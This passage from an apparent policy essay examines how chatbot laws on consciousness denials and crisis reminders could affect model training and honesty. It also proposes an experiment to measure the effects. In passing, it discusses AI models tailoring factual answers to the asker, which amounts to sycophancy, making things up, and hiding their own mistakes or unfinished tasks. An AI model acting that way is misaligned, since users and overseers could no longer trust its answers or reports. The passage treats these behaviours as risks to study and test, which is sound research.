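A developer may still choose the flat denial of consciousness because it is easy to write and easy for an automated grader to check. A grader for uncertain answers has to distinguish honest doubt from a hint that the model is conscious. The denial is also safer under the act, which punishes a claim of consciousness but not an overconfident denial. New York goes further by requiring reminders that flatly deny human emotion, but the app can display them without any change to the model.

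The phrase "capable of emotion" is harder to apply to ordinary expressions of sympathy. Counsellors often say "I'm glad you told me" to someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that says this to a child is literally claiming to have an emotion. A court would probably treat it as a courtesy, but a strict automated grader might not, and training against that grader could make the model colder when a child discloses suicidal thoughts. The developer can avoid the problem by using examples such as "Thank you for telling me" and "That sounds very painful", which are just as kind.

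No experiment in this area shows how training a model to deny being conscious affects its honesty on other subjects. In a discussion forum post, Diacoumis welcomed a change in OpenAI's Model Spec that encourages models to express uncertainty about their consciousness instead of denying it. Diacoumis argues that this better reflects current knowledge, and that truthfulness is probably important for alignment. The argument doesn't depend on models being conscious, because even if they feel nothing, training them to express certainty rewards a confident answer that goes beyond the evidence.

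*Teaching Claude Why* includes two relevant observations, but neither settles whether conduct rules carry over to honesty. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" Teaching a model to say something about itself may therefore not affect its other answers. The researchers also suspected that teaching new facts through chat examples instead of documents could give the assistant character a habit of making things up on that subject. Training on thousands of short denials in chat form might have a similar effect, but this is speculative.

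A company could make matters worse by training the model to tell children that it isn't conscious and tell adults that it is uncertain. The model would then learn to change its answer to a factual question depending on who asks, which is close to sycophancy. It would be better to give everyone the same facts and vary only the wording for a child's age. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised further openness when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour because of local laws, so outsiders might at least learn of such a difference.

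### Complying inside and outside the model

An operator can often satisfy a rule without retraining the model, and that choice affects how far any side effects spread.

| Way to comply | Likely effect on general behaviour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, timer or helpline button in the app | None, unless the text also goes to the model | Follows from the design |
| Output filter | None on the model, though some users get a blocked reply | Researchers have measured empty replies in crisis tests |
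| Rule in the system prompt | Ends when the operator removes the prompt | Anthropic measured a small rise in refusals for one prompt |
| Training on compliant replies alone | Little change outside similar conversations | Measured for agent misconduct, inferred for chatbot rules |
| Training on replies that explain the reasons | Possibly more honesty elsewhere | Measured for agent misconduct, inferred for chatbot rules |
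| Training on documents about principles | Uncertain | Anthropic and OpenAI got conflicting results |

Fixed wording belongs in the app where the law allows. If the interface always displays the crisis line after an alarm, the developer doesn't have to reward the model for reciting the number, and the grader can focus on whether the reply suits the person. Rules about flattery, secrecy and false claims also require training the model. For these, Anthropic's results suggest that a smaller set of difficult, carefully written examples works better than a large set of correct but shallow ones.

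To test the effect of a statutory rule, a developer could train one copy of a model on bare statements that it is an AI, a second on the same statements with reasons, and a third on unrelated chats of the same length. It would then test all three on behavior the rule doesn't cover, such as whether the model points out a mistake it made that the user hasn't noticed, or says that it failed to finish a task. Detecting a change in dishonest answers from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 questions per copy, and the developer should repeat the training several times because runs on the same data can give different results. OpenAI could use its existing tests of the whole Model Spec for part of this work, to check whether a model trained on one new legal rule follows the other principles any better or worse.
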